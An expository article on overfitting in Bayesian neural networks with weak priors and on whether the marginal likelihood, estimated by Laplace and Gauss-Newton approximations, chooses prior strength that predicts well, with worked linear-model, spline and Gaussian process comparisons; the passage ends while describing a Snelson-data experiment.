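# Overfitting in Bayesian neural networks with weak priors, and whether the marginal likelihood detects it

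## The weight prior and the three scores to compare

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each one. Before seeing any data, the modeller chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior, the updated distribution over weights. A weak prior barely constrains the weights, so a flexible network can overfit. It then fits the training data very well, including their random noise, but predicts new data badly.

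The strength of the prior matters, and the common way to choose it is to hold back some data, try several strengths and keep the one that gives the best predictions on the held-back data. The physicist David MacKay (1991) proposed choosing the prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood instead, which needs no held-back data. The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is the probability that the model assigns to the training data before fitting. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, applied the method to modern image classifiers and found that networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that the evidence measures something different from how well a trained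 model will predict, and that models with higher evidence can even predict worse. Judging between these positions requires exact definitions of the prior and the scores.

### The network, the noise and the prior

A network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x into an output, where w is the list of its P weights. To make it a probability model, one adds a statement about how observed values scatter around the output. For regression, where the target y is a real number, the usual choice is Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

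p(y | x, w) = (2πσ²)^(−½) · exp(−(y − f(x; w))² / 2σ²)

For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the Bernoulli likelihood squashes the output into a probability:

p(y = 1 | x, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x; w)))

With more than two classes, the network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that sum to one.

The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance v = 1/δ, where δ is the prior precision. At δ = 100 the standard deviation is 0.1, which keeps nearly every weight close to zero. At δ = 0.01 it is 10, which barely constrains the weights. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Radford Neal (2022) drew random functions from networks with 1,000 hidden units, once with δ = 1 on the input weights and once with δ = 0.04. The curves were visibly wigglier under the weaker prior, δ = 0.04.

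Most people who train networks use such a prior without calling it one. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior density of w is the log likelihood plus the log prior, minus a constant. The log of the Gaussian prior is −(δ/2)‖w‖² plus terms that do not involve w, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate ŵ, therefore minimise

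−Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) + (δ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss and the second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, with δ as its coefficient. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) start from the same equivalence in *laplax*, a software library for Bayesian neural networks. The coefficient depends on how the loss is written. It is δ/N if the loss is an average over N training points, and σ²δ if a regression loss is half the summed squared error, without the division by σ². In regression, a given δ therefore restrains the network less when the assumed noise is small.

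### Training and held-out log likelihood

The training log likelihood is the average log probability that the fitted network gives to its own training data:

(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, ŵ)

In classification, the maximum log likelihood is 0, since no label can have a probability above 1. A Bernoulli network only approaches this value, because a probability of exactly 1 needs an infinite output. In regression, the maximum is −½ log(2πσ²) per point, which the network reaches when its curve passes through every training point. At σ² = 0.1 this is +0.23, which can be positive because the Gaussian likelihood is a density and can exceed 1. The maximum rises without limit as σ² shrinks, so a regression score means little without the noise variance.

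A perfect network, which predicts the true function f and uses the true noise variance σ², has an expected score of −½ log(2πσ²) − ½, because its squared error divided by σ² averages 1. At σ² = 0.1, this score is −0.27. Over a large training set, a score well above −0.27 means that the network has fitted noise.

The training score is useless for choosing the prior precision δ, because it always favours the weakest prior. The exact MAP estimate for a smaller δ has a norm at least as large as the estimate for a larger δ. Otherwise it would also have the higher posterior density under the larger δ. Because its norm is at least as large, its penalty under the smaller δ is too, so it can be the MAP estimate there only if it fits the training data at least as well. Lowering δ therefore never lowers the training log likelihood, except when the optimisation is imperfect.

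The score that people care about is the held-out log likelihood, the average log probability of M new points (x′, y′) that played no part in the fitting. It comes in two versions. A plug-in prediction uses the MAP weights alone:

(1/M) Σₘ log p(y′ₘ | x′ₘ, ŵ)

The posterior predictive averages the probability over all weights in proportion to their posterior density, and takes the logarithm afterwards:

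(1/M) Σₘ log ∫ p(y′ₘ | x′ₘ, w) p(w | D) dw

D is the training data. The two versions can differ greatly for the same network and δ, so anyone comparing either with the evidence has to state which they used.

Held-out log likelihood estimates, up to a constant, how close the predictive distribution is to the distribution that generated the data (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022, *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*). Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of one distribution to the other. This is a good general-purpose target, but it can disagree with other measures of success. One of the paper's examples compares two straight-line models, each fitted to 100,000 points. The first had the right line but the wrong shape of noise, while the second had the right shape of noise but the wrong intercept. The second model had the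 better held-out log likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but the worse root mean squared error (1.025 against 1.000).

Deshpande and colleagues found a larger conflict between error and held-out log likelihood when they fitted two Gaussian processes, which are flexible regression models, to a noisy sine wave. The first followed the wave well, with an error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise variance at 1.6 when the true value was 0.1. The second missed the wave, with an error of 0.737, but had the better held-out log likelihood because its error bars matched the size of its errors.

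In classification, accuracy and log likelihood can likewise rank two models differently. If a classifier is right on 95 of 100 new cases and always 99.9% sure of its answer, its average log likelihood is about −0.35, nearly all of it from the five confident errors. A second classifier that is right on only 90 cases but always 90% sure scores higher, at about −0.33. Weak priors can cause this kind of overconfidence because they allow large weights, which push the predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1. Lowering δ can therefore make a classifier's log likelihood much worse while barely changing its accuracy.

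Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so posterior predictive scores usually come from an approximation, and a worse approximation can score higher. Deshpande and colleagues showed this with a regression line whose slope had an exact 95% posterior interval of 0.63 to 1.07. Of the approximations they tried, the one with the highest held-out log likelihood gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. The model assumed constant noise, but the noise in the data varied, so the needlessly wide uncertainty covered the new points better. A good held-out score is therefore evidence of good predictions, but only weak evidence that the posterior was computed accurately.

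### The evidence and the Occam factor

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

p(D | δ) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | δ) dw

Choosing δ to maximise the evidence is called empirical Bayes. The evidence averages the likelihood over the prior, before any fitting, so it does not automatically favour the most flexible model. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives a small example with the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In one theory, each term is the previous term plus a fixed whole number. In another, each term is a cubic function of the previous term, with fractions as coefficients. Both can reproduce the sequence exactly. But the first theory has about 10,000 possible settings, one of which gives these numbers, so its evidence is about 0.0001. The cubic theory spreads its probability over vastly more sequences, so its evidence is 2.5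 × 10⁻¹², about forty million times smaller.

For a network the same trade-off follows from Bayes' rule in two lines. The rule says that p(D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(w | D) for every w. Take logarithms, average both sides over the posterior, and the result is

log p(D) = (average of log p(D | w) over the posterior) − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term measures how well the network fits the training data, summed over data points and averaged over the posterior on the weights. The second is the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which is zero when the data provide no information about the weights and grows as the posterior narrows or moves away from zero.

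This penalty comes from the Occam factor. For a single weight, MacKay defines the factor as the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, and interprets its logarithm as the information gained about the weight. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente et al., 2020) uses an exact version, the evidence divided by the highest likelihood any weights achieve, which always lies between 0 and 1. The log evidence per training point therefore cannot exceed the maximum training score, which is 0 for classification and +0.23 for regression at σ² = 0.1.

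A model with one weight shows how the two terms change with δ. Suppose the data alone would place the weight at 1, give or take 0.1. The fit and the log evidence can then be calculated exactly, and the table gives both relative to the best possible fit.

| δ | Average fit | KL penalty | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.87 | 4.88 | −5.74 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 2.30 | −2.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.50 | 4.11 | −4.61 |
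| 0.0001 | −0.50 | 6.41 | −6.91 |

At δ = 10 the prior is too strong because a weight of 1 lies three prior standard deviations from zero, and both columns are worse as a result. The evidence peaks near δ = 1, where the width of the prior matches the size of the weight. As δ decreases further, the evidence falls steadily, and the KL column accounts for the entire drop.

In the last three rows, the log evidence drops by 4.1 between δ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, while the posterior stays at about 1 ± 0.1 and its predictions barely change. The evidence penalizes the width of the prior whether or not that width does any harm, a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject. When a weak prior also lets a network fit noise, the evidence and the held-out score fall together. But the evidence can fall without any overfitting, so the formula does not guarantee that the two agree.

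Lotfi and colleagues also conclude from the identity that the evidence leaves out a benefit of averaging predictions over draws of the weights. The identity's first term averages the log probabilities from single draws. The posterior predictive averages the probabilities before taking the log, so it improves when different draws make different mistakes. The log evidence is also the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each training point given the points before it, but the early predictions in that sum rest on almost no data.

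### Estimating the evidence of a network

For a network of any size the integral over weights has no closed form. The estimate in widest use is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on ŵ. Its width in each direction comes from the curvature of the loss: where the loss rises steeply around ŵ, the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow. In the form that Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give, converted to δ, the estimate is

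log p(D | δ) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (δ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (P/2) log δ − ½ log det(C + δI)

- log p(D | ŵ) is the training log likelihood at the MAP weights, summed over points. It improves as δ falls.
- −(δ/2)‖ŵ‖² is the weight decay penalty, a charge for weights that are large by the standard of the prior.
- (P/2) log δ comes from the height of the prior density. A wide prior is low everywhere, so this term falls as δ falls.
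- −½ log det(C + δI) measures the volume of the posterior. C is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss, I is the identity matrix, and a sharply curved loss means a small volume and a low score.

If c₁, c₂ and so on are the curvatures along the principal directions of C, the last two terms add up to −½ Σᵢ log(1 + cᵢ/δ). A direction that the data barely constrain, such as an unused weight, has cᵢ far below δ and subtracts almost nothing from the log evidence. A direction that the data determine well subtracts about ½ log(cᵢ/δ), which is the log of the prior width over the posterior width, as in MacKay's Occam factor. Each tenfold cut in δ subtracts another 1.15 for every such direction. Lowering δ also improves the fit and reduces the weight decay penalty, and the evidence peaks where these gains no longer exceed what the two terms subtract.

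The matrix C is difficult to compute exactly because the exact curvature requires second derivatives of the network with respect to every pair of weights. At imperfectly trained weights, some curvatures can also be negative, in which case the Gaussian does not exist. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation (GGN) avoids both problems. As Immer (2020) explains in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, the exact curvature is the sum of two parts. The first uses only first derivatives of the network output, weighted by the curvature of the noise model. The second multiplies the network's second derivatives by the residuals, which are the gaps between targets and predictions. The GGN keeps only the first part, which can never be negative.

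The GGN treats the network's output as linear in the weights near ŵ. This approximation is exact for a model that really is linear in its weights. It is also exact when all residuals are zero, which in regression means that the curve passes through every training point. Immer describes this case as a sign of overfitting. He argues that predictions from a GGN posterior should also use the linearized network, and that sampling weights for the original network can fail badly.

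The GGN also limits how many directions can add to the penalty. With N training points and a single output, C has at most N positive curvatures, however many weights the network has. For a fixed C, a tenfold cut in δ can therefore lower these two terms by at most 1.15 per training point. In classification, C changes with the network's predictions because the GGN includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain, so the estimated penalty can shrink just when the weights grow extreme. Pal and Rai add that in networks with ReLU activation, rescaling the weights can change the estimate, and the δ it selects, without changing the function.

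### Three meanings of overfitting

Neal claims that a Bayesian network should escape overfitting provided that the modeller has chosen both the model and the prior properly. A very small δ, chosen for convenience and not from any belief that weights of 100 are normal, breaks that condition. Some Bayesians go further than Neal and hold that overfitting is not a concern for a network with a full posterior. In his University of Edinburgh lecture notes, *Bayesian model choice*, Iain Murray writes that fully Bayesian procedures "can't suffer from 'overfitting' exactly, because parameters aren't fitted". That is right as a matter of terminology, since these procedures integrate over weights instead of picking the best ones, but Murray also warns that the predictions can depend heavily on the model and the prior.

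Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies what is supposed to be overfitting. The MAP weights can overfit because an optimiser fits them and a small δ barely constrains them. The symptom is a training log likelihood near its maximum while the plug-in score on held-out data falls. Murray's argument does not apply to this case, which is the one most users of weight decay face.

The posterior predictive is harder to classify because it doesn't pick a single set of weights, yet its held-out log likelihood can still fall as δ shrinks. In a model that is linear in its weights with Gaussian noise, the mean of the posterior predictive is the same curve as the MAP prediction, so if the MAP curve follows the noise, the mean does too. Averaging over the posterior adds error bars that reflect uncertainty about the weights, which reduces the loss in log likelihood but doesn't straighten the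 curve. A weak prior also harms predictions away from the data, where the posterior predictive falls back on the prior, because enormous outputs are typical under a prior with tiny δ. Murray's example of a model that is too complicated is similar. It has a million narrow bumps and only 20 observations, so its predictions stay close to the prior nearly everywhere. Whether or not these two failures count as overfitting, the score on new data is lower than a stronger prior would have given, and a method for choosing δ should detect that.

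Empirical Bayes integrates over the weights but still fits the prior's settings, δ, to the data. Neal gives such settings their own prior and averages over them too, though he still thinks it prudent to hold out some data. Murray acknowledges that choosing even two settings, the spread of the weights and the noise level, by maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit, though it is less prone to overfitting than fitting every weight.

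The fit-minus-KL identity implies that a prior concentrated tightly around one badly overfitted set of weights can have nearly the highest possible evidence. The data barely change such a prior, so the KL penalty is close to zero and the fit is close to its maximum. Lotfi and colleagues argue from this case that the Occam factor does not protect against overfitting once the search includes such priors. A prior with its mean fixed at zero and a single δ for all weights cannot be concentrated around an arbitrary solution, so the evidence has far less room to overfit than when thousands of prior settings are free.

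## A linear model that can be solved exactly

The simplest model that can overfit has one weight for every data point. Take n separate directions, and let each data point z measure the weight w of its own direction with Gaussian noise:

z = w + noise, with σ² = 1

The directions are independent, so every score has an exact formula. If the squared weights average 1, the squared measurements average 2, half from the weights and half from the noise.

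### Four scores from one formula

With a prior variance of v = 1/δ, the posterior of each weight is a Gaussian with mean s·z and variance s, where s = v/(v + 1). The MAP estimate is therefore s·z, the measurement z shrunk towards zero. The factor s is 1/2 at δ = 1 and almost 1 at δ = 0.0001, where the estimate nearly equals the measurement, including its noise.

To get held-out data, measure every direction again with fresh noise. Averaged over the noise, the four scores per data point are

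- Training: −½ log 2π − (1 − s)²
- Held-out, plug-in: −½ log 2π − ½[1 + (1 − s)² + s²]
- Held-out, posterior predictive: −½ log 2π(1 + s) − ½[1 + (1 − s)² + s²]/(1 + s)
- Log evidence: −½ log 2π(1 + v) − 1/(1 + v)

The bracketed term in the two held-out scores is the sum of three errors. The 1 comes from noise in the new measurement, (1 − s)² from shrinking the true weight, and s² from the training noise that the estimate has fitted. The posterior predictive has the same errors but a larger variance, 1 + s. For the evidence, each measurement is a draw from the prior plus a draw of noise, so its variance is 1 + v.

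| δ | Training | Held-out, plug-in | Held-out, posterior predictive | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.75 | −1.84 | −1.80 | −1.88 |
| 1 | −1.17 | −1.67 | −1.62 | −1.77 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −1.84 | −1.72 | −2.21 |
| 0.01 | −0.92 | −1.91 | −1.76 | −3.24 |
| 0.0001 | −0.92 | −1.92 | −1.77 | −5.52 |

The scores in the training column rise towards their maximum of −0.919 as the prior weakens. The true weights would give a score of only −1.42 on average, so the excess above that is fitted noise. Even at δ = 1, the best setting, the training score is above −1.42. With one weight per data point, the estimate always fits some noise, so a training score above −1.42 does not prove that δ is wrong.

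Both held-out scores and the evidence peak at δ = 1, where the prior variance equals the average squared weight, so maximising the evidence here gives the δ with the best held-out scores. From δ = 1 to δ = 0.0001, the plug-in score falls by 0.25 and the training score rises by exactly the same amount. The posterior predictive score falls by only 0.14, because its wider error bars cover part of the copied noise. Both held-out scores then level off, because once an estimate has copied all the noise in its measurement, weakening the prior further can't make it worse in this model. A nonlinear network can overfit more, because a weak prior also leaves the curve between the data points less constrained.

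For small δ, the log evidence per direction is close to −0.919 − ½ log(1/δ), so it falls without limit as δ approaches 0. With 1,000 directions, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the total log evidence by about 2,288 and the total posterior predictive score on 1,000 new measurements by about 5.

This difference in scale can reverse a ranking. A prior ten times too strong (δ = 10) and one ten times too weak (δ = 0.1) have the same plug-in score. The posterior predictive is better under the weak prior (−1.72 against −1.80), but the evidence is much better under the strong one (−1.88 against −2.21). So although the evidence and the posterior predictive peak at the same δ, the evidence is not a reliable guide to which of two imperfect priors predicts better. This matters in practice because people often compare only a few settings, none of them ideal.

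The steep fall is useful for a different purpose, identifying which prior generated the data. Between v = 1 and v = 100, the evidence differs by 1.47 per point and the posterior predictive by 0.14. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) contains a similar experiment with 1,000 unknowns, a true prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.05. It splits each measurement into two noisy parts and scores one part given the other, under the true prior variance and under wrong ones. The score separated the priors more sharply as more of the information went into the scored part. In the limit, nothing is left to condition on and the score is the evidence.

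### Choosing δ from a finite sample

The table uses exact averages, which are not available in practice. With real measurements, the evidence peaks at v = (average z²) − 1, or at v = 0 if that is negative. *On Asymptotic Properties of Hyperparameter Estimators for Kernel-based Regularization Methods* (Mu, Chen and Ljung, 2017) compares this choice of v with the one from Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which estimates the prediction error from the training data and the known noise variance. When the data determine all directions equally well, both methods give the same v for every data set.

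The rule is close to the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks a set of noisy measurements towards zero. James and Stein showed that this gives a smaller expected squared error than using the measurements unchanged. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains their estimator as empirical Bayes, because it is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior whose variance is estimated from the data, with the sum of z² divided by n − 2 instead of n. Using the measurements unchanged is the limit δ → 0, so in this model empirical Bayes has a proven advantage over having no prior.

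The chosen v still varies from sample to sample. If every squared weight is 1, the average of z² over 100 directions has a standard deviation of 0.24, so v is typically between 0.75 and 1.25. At either end of that range, the plug-in score is worse by about 0.005 or less. With ten directions the standard deviation is 0.77, and an unlucky sample can give v = 0, which sets every weight to zero. Marion and Saad (1996), in *Finite-size effects in Bayesian model selection and generalization*, concluded from such finite-sample effects that the evidence does not optimise generalisation even for a linear problem that the model can learn. They are right, but in this model the effect on the score is already negligible with 100 directions.

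### When the data determine some weights better than others

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. A linear model with the same δ for all weights can always be rotated into separate directions without changing the prior, and the measurements then take the form

z = d·w + noise

A large d means that the data determine the weight well. Write a = d². The fitted value is now va/(1 + va) times z, so the model shrinks poorly determined directions most. Up to constants, each direction contributes the following to the expected log evidence and to the expected squared error of the fitted value:

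- Log evidence: −½ log(1 + va) − ½(1 + aw²)/(1 + va)
- Squared error: [aw² + (va)²]/(1 + va)²

The error here is the error at the training inputs, against the true values without noise. Differentiating with respect to v, summing over directions and setting the result to zero gives one condition for each score:

- The evidence is stationary where Σ a²(w² − v)/(1 + va)² = 0
- The prediction error is stationary where Σ a²(w² − v)/(1 + va)³ = 0

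Mu and colleagues derived both conditions in matrix form for any zero-mean Gaussian prior. The conditions differ only in one extra factor of 1/(1 + va).

Each condition makes v a weighted average of the squared weights. If the weights resemble draws from the prior, their squares average about the same in well-determined directions as in poorly determined ones. Every weighting then gives about the same v, and the two scores agree.

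The v that maximises the evidence and the v that predicts best can differ when the size of the weights depends on a. For a direction with va far above 1, the evidence weighting a²/(1 + va)² is nearly constant, at 1/v². The prediction weighting keeps falling as a grows, because the data determine such a weight and the prior hardly affects its fitted value. Maximising the evidence therefore fits the prior largely to weights that the prior barely affects, whereas the best v for prediction depends more on the weights that the data leave uncertain.

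Suppose that half the directions have a = 100 and w² = 1, while the other half have a = 1 and w² = 0. The evidence peaks at v = 0.83, or δ = 1.2, but the prediction error is lowest at v = 0.35, or δ = 2.9. The large, well-determined weights make the evidence favour a wide prior, which then fits noise in the directions with no signal. If the poorly determined directions hold the signal instead, the evidence favours a prior that is too narrow.

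| Weights | δ at the evidence peak | δ with lowest error | Squared error at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100, w² = 1; a = 1, w² = 0 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.60, 0.54 |
| a = 100, w² = 0.1; a = 1, w² = 1 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 0.87, 0.74 |

In the second row the well-determined weights are small, so the evidence peaks at too strong a prior and the model shrinks away real signal in the other half. In both rows, the evidence still gives a better result than no prior (δ = 0), for which the squared error would be 1. It achieves nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement in the first row but only about half in the second.

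More data do not make the two choices of v agree. Mu and colleagues showed that as the data set grows, SURE leads to the v with the lowest prediction error, while the evidence leads to the plain average of the squared weights. The best v for prediction is an average in which each squared weight counts in proportion to 1/a. In the first row of the table, multiplying every a by a very large number moves the evidence peak to v = 0.5 and the best v for prediction to about 0.01, which widens the gap between them from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 50. But the gap matters less as the data set grows, because any fixed prior then has less influence.

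However, the limit of the evidence does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, and Mu and colleagues use this to explain why the evidence can be more robust than SURE when some directions are very poorly determined. The v that maximises the evidence also converges to its limit at least as fast as the v obtained from SURE.

The results so far apply to predictions at the training inputs. New inputs may vary in directions that the training inputs barely covered. If they vary equally in all directions, the prediction error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, and the condition becomes Σ a(w² − v)/(1 + va)³ = 0, with a in place of a². Poorly determined directions then get even more weight. In the first row of the table, the best δ rises from 2.9 to about 10, and the prior at the evidence peak gives almost nine times the lowest possible error.

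### Smoothing splines

Statisticians met the same disagreement in the 1980s when fitting smooth curves to noisy points. A smoothing spline is the curve that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on roughness. The penalty's multiplier, λ, corresponds to δ. A small λ is a weak prior and lets the curve follow the noise. The curve is a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and their amplitudes take the place of the weights. The data determine the amplitudes of the slow waves well and those of the fast waves poorly.

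Wahba (1985), in *A Comparison of GCV and GML for Choosing the Smoothing Parameter*, compared two ways to set λ. Generalised maximum likelihood (GML) is the evidence, adapted to a prior that leaves a few simple curves, such as straight lines, unpenalised. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) approximates the error from leaving out one data point at a time, and minimises

GCV = (average squared residual) / (1 − t/N)²

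where t is the effective number of weights, the sum of all the shrinkage factors.

GCV does not require the noise variance, but it does require data points that carry information about each other. In the model at the start of this section, the average squared residual is 2(1 − s)² and t/N is s, so GCV equals 2 for every δ. Leaving out a measurement removes all the data about its weight, so the prediction for it is zero whatever the prior. GCV is better suited to curve fitting, where each point can be predicted from its neighbours.

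Wahba found that if the true curve is smooth enough, GML chooses a smaller λ than GCV, and GML's prediction error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. For rough curves, the two methods behave similarly. Her argument relied on heuristic assumptions. Lukas (1995), in *On the discrepancy principle and generalised maximum likelihood for regularisation*, proved that GML undersmooths smooth curves in large samples, and extended the result to problems where the data are indirect measurements of the curve.

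The stationarity conditions explain why smoothness matters. Lukas recounts Wahba's calculation for a curve whose waves all have the size that the prior predicts, so that w² is equal in every direction. For such a curve, the λ from GML is exactly the λ that minimizes expected error. But if a curve has a finite roughness penalty, its squared weights have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero among the fast waves. The large weights are then in the well-determined directions, as in the first row of the table above, and the evidence peaks at too weak a prior.

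The difference grows slowly. For a cubic spline and a very smooth curve, Lukas's bounds imply that the squared error under GML shrinks like N^(−4/5), while the best λ achieves N^(−8/9). GML's relative disadvantage therefore grows by about 23% with each tenfold increase in data. Wahba's simulations are consistent with a slow effect:

- With 32 points the results were mixed. GCV did better when the noise was small, and the two were close when it was larger.
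- With 64 points GCV was somewhat better.
- With 128 points it was clearly better.

Lukas did not regard these experiments as conclusive support for the theory, although GML was consistently the less efficient method in them.

When the prior is right, maximum likelihood does better than generalized cross validation (GCV). Stein (1990), in *A Comparison of Generalized Cross Validation and Modified Maximum Likelihood*, assumed that the curve is a draw from the prior. For a linear spline with equally spaced points, the GCV estimate has twice the variance of the likelihood estimate in large samples. Stein conjectured that the difference is even larger for higher-order splines.

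GCV can also overfit badly, because it has a small chance of selecting a λ close to zero. *Behavior near zero of the distribution of GCV smoothing parameter estimates* (Wahba and Wang, 1995) derives an upper bound on the probability that GCV has a minimum at zero, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Cross-validation is therefore not a safe check on the evidence when there are few data points.

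### Priors of the wrong shape

In the spline problem, the prior is wrong about the relative sizes of the weights, and λ can only correct their overall scale. The same problem arises more generally with Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions. A correlation function specifies how similar a function's values at two inputs are likely to be, and if it is wrong, no choice of scale makes the prior right.

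In *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, Bachoc (2013) first fixed the correlation function and estimated only the prior variance, the counterpart of v. The data had no noise, so this variance affects only the error bars, not the predicted values. Maximum likelihood, which here means maximising the evidence, sets the variance from the whole data set at once. Cross-validation sets it so that the squared leave-one-out errors match their predicted size on average.

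With the right correlation function, the likelihood estimate has a variance of 2/n, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate. The cross-validation estimate's variance is never lower and can be far higher. Bachoc drew 70 points in five dimensions and made the correlation function increasingly wrong by changing its smoothness or its length scale. Both estimates became biased, and more data did not remove the bias. The likelihood estimate became biased faster, and once the correlation function was wrong enough, cross-validation gave better error bars.

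This result depends on where the data points lie. When Bachoc placed them on a regular grid, cross-validation became the less robust method. Leaving out one grid point tests predictions only at grid points, and a variance that suits those predictions can be badly wrong elsewhere.

A further test used 100 data points from the Ishigami function, a standard smooth test function with three inputs. With a correlation function suited to rough functions, the likelihood gave predictive variances that were wrong by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.2 for cross-validation. With a suitable, well-tuned correlation function, both were wrong by a factor of about 1.3.

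Bachoc also estimated the length scales, which do change the predicted values. On a test function with ten inputs, using a smooth correlation function and a separate length scale for each input, estimation by likelihood gave a mean squared error of 0.86 and cross-validation gave 1.21. With an unsuitable, rough correlation function, the errors were almost equal, at 2.03 and 1.99. Cross-validation's robustness to a wrong prior therefore helps less when there are many settings to estimate, because its estimates are noisier.

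The model can also be wrong. In *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule*, Marion and Saad (1994) trained a linear model on examples from a nonlinear rule, which it could never reproduce exactly. They calculated which settings maximise the evidence and which give the best performance, and concluded that the evidence is a misleading guide in the nonlinear case. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that generalized cross-validation finds the best δ for a linear model with many weights in large samples, even if the model is wrong, provided that the error in the model shrinks towards zero. The proof also covers zero and negative values of δ.

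A prior whose scale is tuned to the data can give worse estimates than no prior. Ju, Wahlberg and Hjalmarsson (2025), in *Excess Mean Squared Error of Empirical Bayes Estimators*, estimated 20 weights from 50 observations in which the variance of the signal was ten times that of the noise. Under their prior, the weights decay smoothly at a fixed rate. Over 100 simulated data sets, ordinary least squares, which uses no prior, estimated the weights more accurately than the same model with this prior, whether its scale was tuned by the evidence, SURE or GCV.

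Mu and colleagues had proved that a sufficiently weak prior of any such shape gives a lower expected error than least squares, so some setting in this example was better than no prior. All three methods probably made the prior too strong. An evidence peak well away from δ = 0 therefore does not prove that the data support strong regularisation.

### Evidence and the number of weights

Modellers also use the evidence to choose how many weights a model should have, and a weak prior affects this choice too. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, discuss a formula for comparing a model with a smaller one that sets some of its weights to zero. The ratio of their evidences, smaller to larger, is the posterior density of the extra weights at zero divided by their prior density at zero. For one weight in the model at the start of this section, the ratio is

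√(1 + v) · exp(−z²v / 2(1 + v))

For a measurement of z = 3, three standard deviations from zero, the evidence favours keeping the weight by about 7 to 1 at δ = 1 and by about 9 to 1 at δ = 0.01. At δ = 0.0001 the two models are nearly level, with dropping the weight slightly ahead, and at δ = 0.000001 the evidence favours dropping it by 11 to 1. Yet under each of the last three priors the posterior puts the weight at about 3, give or take 1. The evidence changes because the penalty of ½ log(1/δ) grows until it outweighs the improvement in fit. Choosing a tiny δ because it seems uninformative, and then using the evidence to choose the size of the model, therefore biases the result towards small models.

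Polson and Sokolov mainly study double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains weights. They fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. Degree 5 worked well. At degree 20, the curve passed through every point but swung wildly between them. Beyond about degree 30, the test error fell again.

Polson and Sokolov define Bayesian double descent as a second fall in expected error once the number of weights exceeds the number of data points, and attribute it to the prior. The marginal likelihood tends to be higher for smaller models. They argue that this does not conflict with double descent, because a good prior on the weights can keep a large model's error low even when a smaller model has a higher marginal likelihood.

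The argument is sound within its scope, but the paper's examples do not test it. The double descent curve comes from fits without an explicit prior, and the plot of evidence against model size comes from a separate polynomial example. The paper also reports only that degree 50 beats degree 20, which is the worst case, and not that it beats degree 5.

The linear model explains the peak at degree 20. Each fit uses the smallest weights that fit the data as closely as possible, which is the limit of the MAP estimate as δ → 0. In a direction with d² = a, noise adds v²a/(1 + va)² to the expected squared error of the weight. This is never more than v/4, but in the limit of no prior it becomes 1/a. When there are about as many weights as data points, some directions have an a close to zero, and their weights become very large. Beyond that point, adding more polynomials can only raise the smallest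 a among the directions that the data determine, so the error comes down again. A moderate δ would have limited the error from noise at every degree.

The evidence is a poor detector of this kind of failure. In a direction with a = 0.0001 and w² = 1, weakening the prior from v = 1 to v = 100 changes the log evidence by about 0.00002, because the training data contain almost no information about that weight. But for a new input that depends strongly on the weight, with d = 1, the posterior predictive score falls from −1.77 to −3.24.

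## A network on the Snelson regression data

How well the data determine each direction in weight space depends only on the inputs in a linear model, but in a neural network it also depends on the weights. Since δ influences which weights training finds, the formulas from the linear model hold only near the MAP estimate, and we need an experiment to test whether choosing δ by the evidence still gives a good value.

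Immer ran such an experiment on the Snelson data, a standard test problem with one input and one output. The data are noisy points scattered around a smooth curve, and Immer added a gap in the inputs to make the problem harder and overfitting easier to observe. The experiment used 150 training points and 1,000 test points. The network had five hidden layers of 25 tanh units and 2,676 weights including biases, or about 18 per training point.

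Immer trained one network for each pair of settings on a grid, with σ² from 0.001 to 10 and δ from 0.0001 to 100, running the Adam optimiser until it converged to a MAP estimate. Immer then compared the training log likelihood, the held-out plug-in log likelihood and a Laplace estimate of the evidence, computed with the GGN. The evidence estimate takes little computation here because the determinant of a 150 × 150 matrix, with one row per training point, can replace that of a 2,676 × 2,676 matrix.

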